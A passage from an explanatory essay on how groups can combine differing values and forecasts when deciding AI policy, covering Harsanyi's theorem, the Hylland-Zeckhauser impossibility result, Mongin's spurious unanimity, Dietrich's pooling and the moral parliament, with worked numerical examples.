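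Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, this lowers the value of the future by two percentage points, because that 1% produces harm instead of good. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good from the other 99%. Laws already forbid many threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any law could draw the line clearly enough to prevent all the harmful ones. They add that they have not studied the subject in depth.

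Trade also depends on who has something to offer. If a few people control AI, most moral views may have nobody to represent them in the bargaining. A majority could also ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about them. And a deal can ignore the interests of those who take no part in it, such as animals, future generations or AIs. So a trade that both sides welcome is not necessarily fair or good, though it can let them avoid conflict without bringing their values closer together.

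### Deciding together with a shared forecast

A group can also try to combine its members' values directly. The economist John Harsanyi proved a famous theorem about this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that each person and the group as a whole choose consistently between gambles, by the standard rules of decision theory. Suppose also that the group follows its members whenever they all agree. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

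W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a number that describes how strongly they prefer one option to another, and a₁ is the weight the group gives it. The sum follows, roughly, from two requirements. If all the members are indifferent between two options, the group must be too, so its ranking can depend only on their utilities. And since each member values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results, the group's ranking must respect those averages, which only a weighted sum does.

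Suppose Ingrid and Nadia agree on what each of three policies would lead to. We set each person's best policy at 10 and their worst at 0. Nadia rates the middle policy 8, which means she likes it as much as an 80% chance of her best policy and a 20% chance of her worst.

| Policy | Ingrid | Nadia | Equal weights | Ingrid counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governs | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
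| AI advises and people decide | 7 | 8 | 15 | 29 |
| No advanced AI | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The middle option wins as long as Ingrid has between about 22% and 73% of the total weight, so two people could disagree widely about the weights and still agree on the policy. Outside that range, the result depends on the weights, which the theorem doesn't specify. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the original theorem allows some people to count for more than others unless we add an assumption of equality.

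Even equal weights aren't fully neutral, because the result depends on how we scale each person's numbers. If we doubled all of Nadia's numbers, they would describe the same preferences but give her twice as much influence on the sum. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 10 avoids this, but it assumes that Ingrid and Nadia have the same amount at stake. If Nadia thinks losing self-government would be a catastrophe and Ingrid thinks the choice is fairly unimportant, Nadia can reasonably object to the scale.

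The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic doubt. He thought Harsanyi's theorems had little to do with utilitarianism (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2016), because their utility numbers describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well anyone's life goes. Fleurbaey and Mongin, however, defend the theorem's importance for utilitarians. Even if Sen is right, the theorem is useful here because Ingrid and Nadia want to combine their values, whether or not those values are about welfare.

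### When the forecasts differ too

Real disputes over AI usually involve different forecasts as well as different values, which makes joint decisions much harder. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a group can meet three conditions only if it takes its beliefs from a single member and ignores everyone else's. The group must form its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, accept any probability they all agree on, and never choose one option when everyone prefers another.

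Suppose Felix wants AI to replace human government, and Nadia wants people to stay in charge. They are considering whether to launch a powerful new AI. Felix thinks there is a 90% chance that it will take over, and Nadia thinks there is a 90% chance that it will remain a tool. Both give not launching a score of 0.

| | Felix's score | Nadia's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes over | 5 | −10 | −5 |
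| The AI remains a tool | −10 | 5 | −5 |
| Expected score by their own forecast | 3.5 | 3.5 | |

Both favour launching, because each expects a value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. But whatever the AI does, one of them will gain 5 and the other will lose 10. With equal weights, the total is −5, so the group should not launch, no matter which probability it adopts. A rule that follows every unanimous preference would require the group to launch anyway.

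People can agree on a choice for contradictory reasons, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and look forward to that. Others want it because they expect it to add only a little convenience and leave their traditions intact. Mongin argues that an aid organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because their reasons contradict each other. Their agreement isn't a reason against building it either.

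This matters for AI because people with opposite hopes can support the same project. A coalition for faster development could include people who expect AI to remain under human control and people who hope that it won't. If discussion led them to the same forecast, the coalition would break up, because their different forecasts had hidden a disagreement about values.

One response is to count unanimous preferences only when people also agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, showed that this avoids the impossibility. The group's values and probabilities are then each a weighted sum of its members'. They illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. If they had similar beliefs, neither would fight. But this solution doesn't determine the weights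 either, and there are now two sets of them, one for values and one for probabilities.

A group's decision can also depend on how it combines its members' forecasts. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, argues that a group should add up its members' values but combine their probabilities by multiplication if it wants to revise its beliefs properly when new evidence arrives. In the typical pair from the forecasting project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, one person put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%. Their ordinary average is about 11.6%, while Dietrich's method with equal weights gives about 2.4%. If we treat these as the risk of a single launch, a group that adopted Jones's cut-off of 4.9% would refuse to launch at 11.6% but go ahead at 2.4%.

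Agreement on a forecast isn't always a reason to accept it, either. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own ball, and put it back. If 5% of the balls are white, someone who draws a white one will think there is a 5% chance that the other person did too. So if both draw white, both will say there is a 5% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears these answers can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two people can work this out too once they tell each other their answers. People should likewise share their evidence about AI before combining their forecasts, because simply averaging them may miss something the group could work out together.

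Ingrid and Nadia avoid all these difficulties because they already share a forecast. They can rule out any policy that both consider worse than another, and when both support a policy, they know they expect the same results from it. They still have to decide how much each person's values should count.

### A parliament of moral theories

The moral parliament, which Bostrom mentioned in defence of his paper on timing, is another way to combine values. It was originally meant to help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Someone who gives 60% probability to an impersonal view and 40% to a person-affecting one might support a long pause in AI development and heavy spending on medicine for people now alive.

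An advantage of this method is that delegates for a theory with few seats can still win on the issues that matter most to that theory, if those issues matter less to the other theories. The main objection is that the method doesn't settle the number of seats or the rules of the debate, and the result depends on both. Ord also notes that a trade has a default outcome if the two sides don't reach a deal, but a person who is uncertain about morality has nothing like it. Without a default, it is unclear what a delegate can fall back on when the others make a bad offer.

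One person can at least assign the seats according to her confidence in each theory. A society has no single degree of confidence to use. It could assign seats by how many people believe each theory, how many philosophers do, or how strong the arguments for it are, but Ingrid, Paul and Nadia may well disagree about which method to use.
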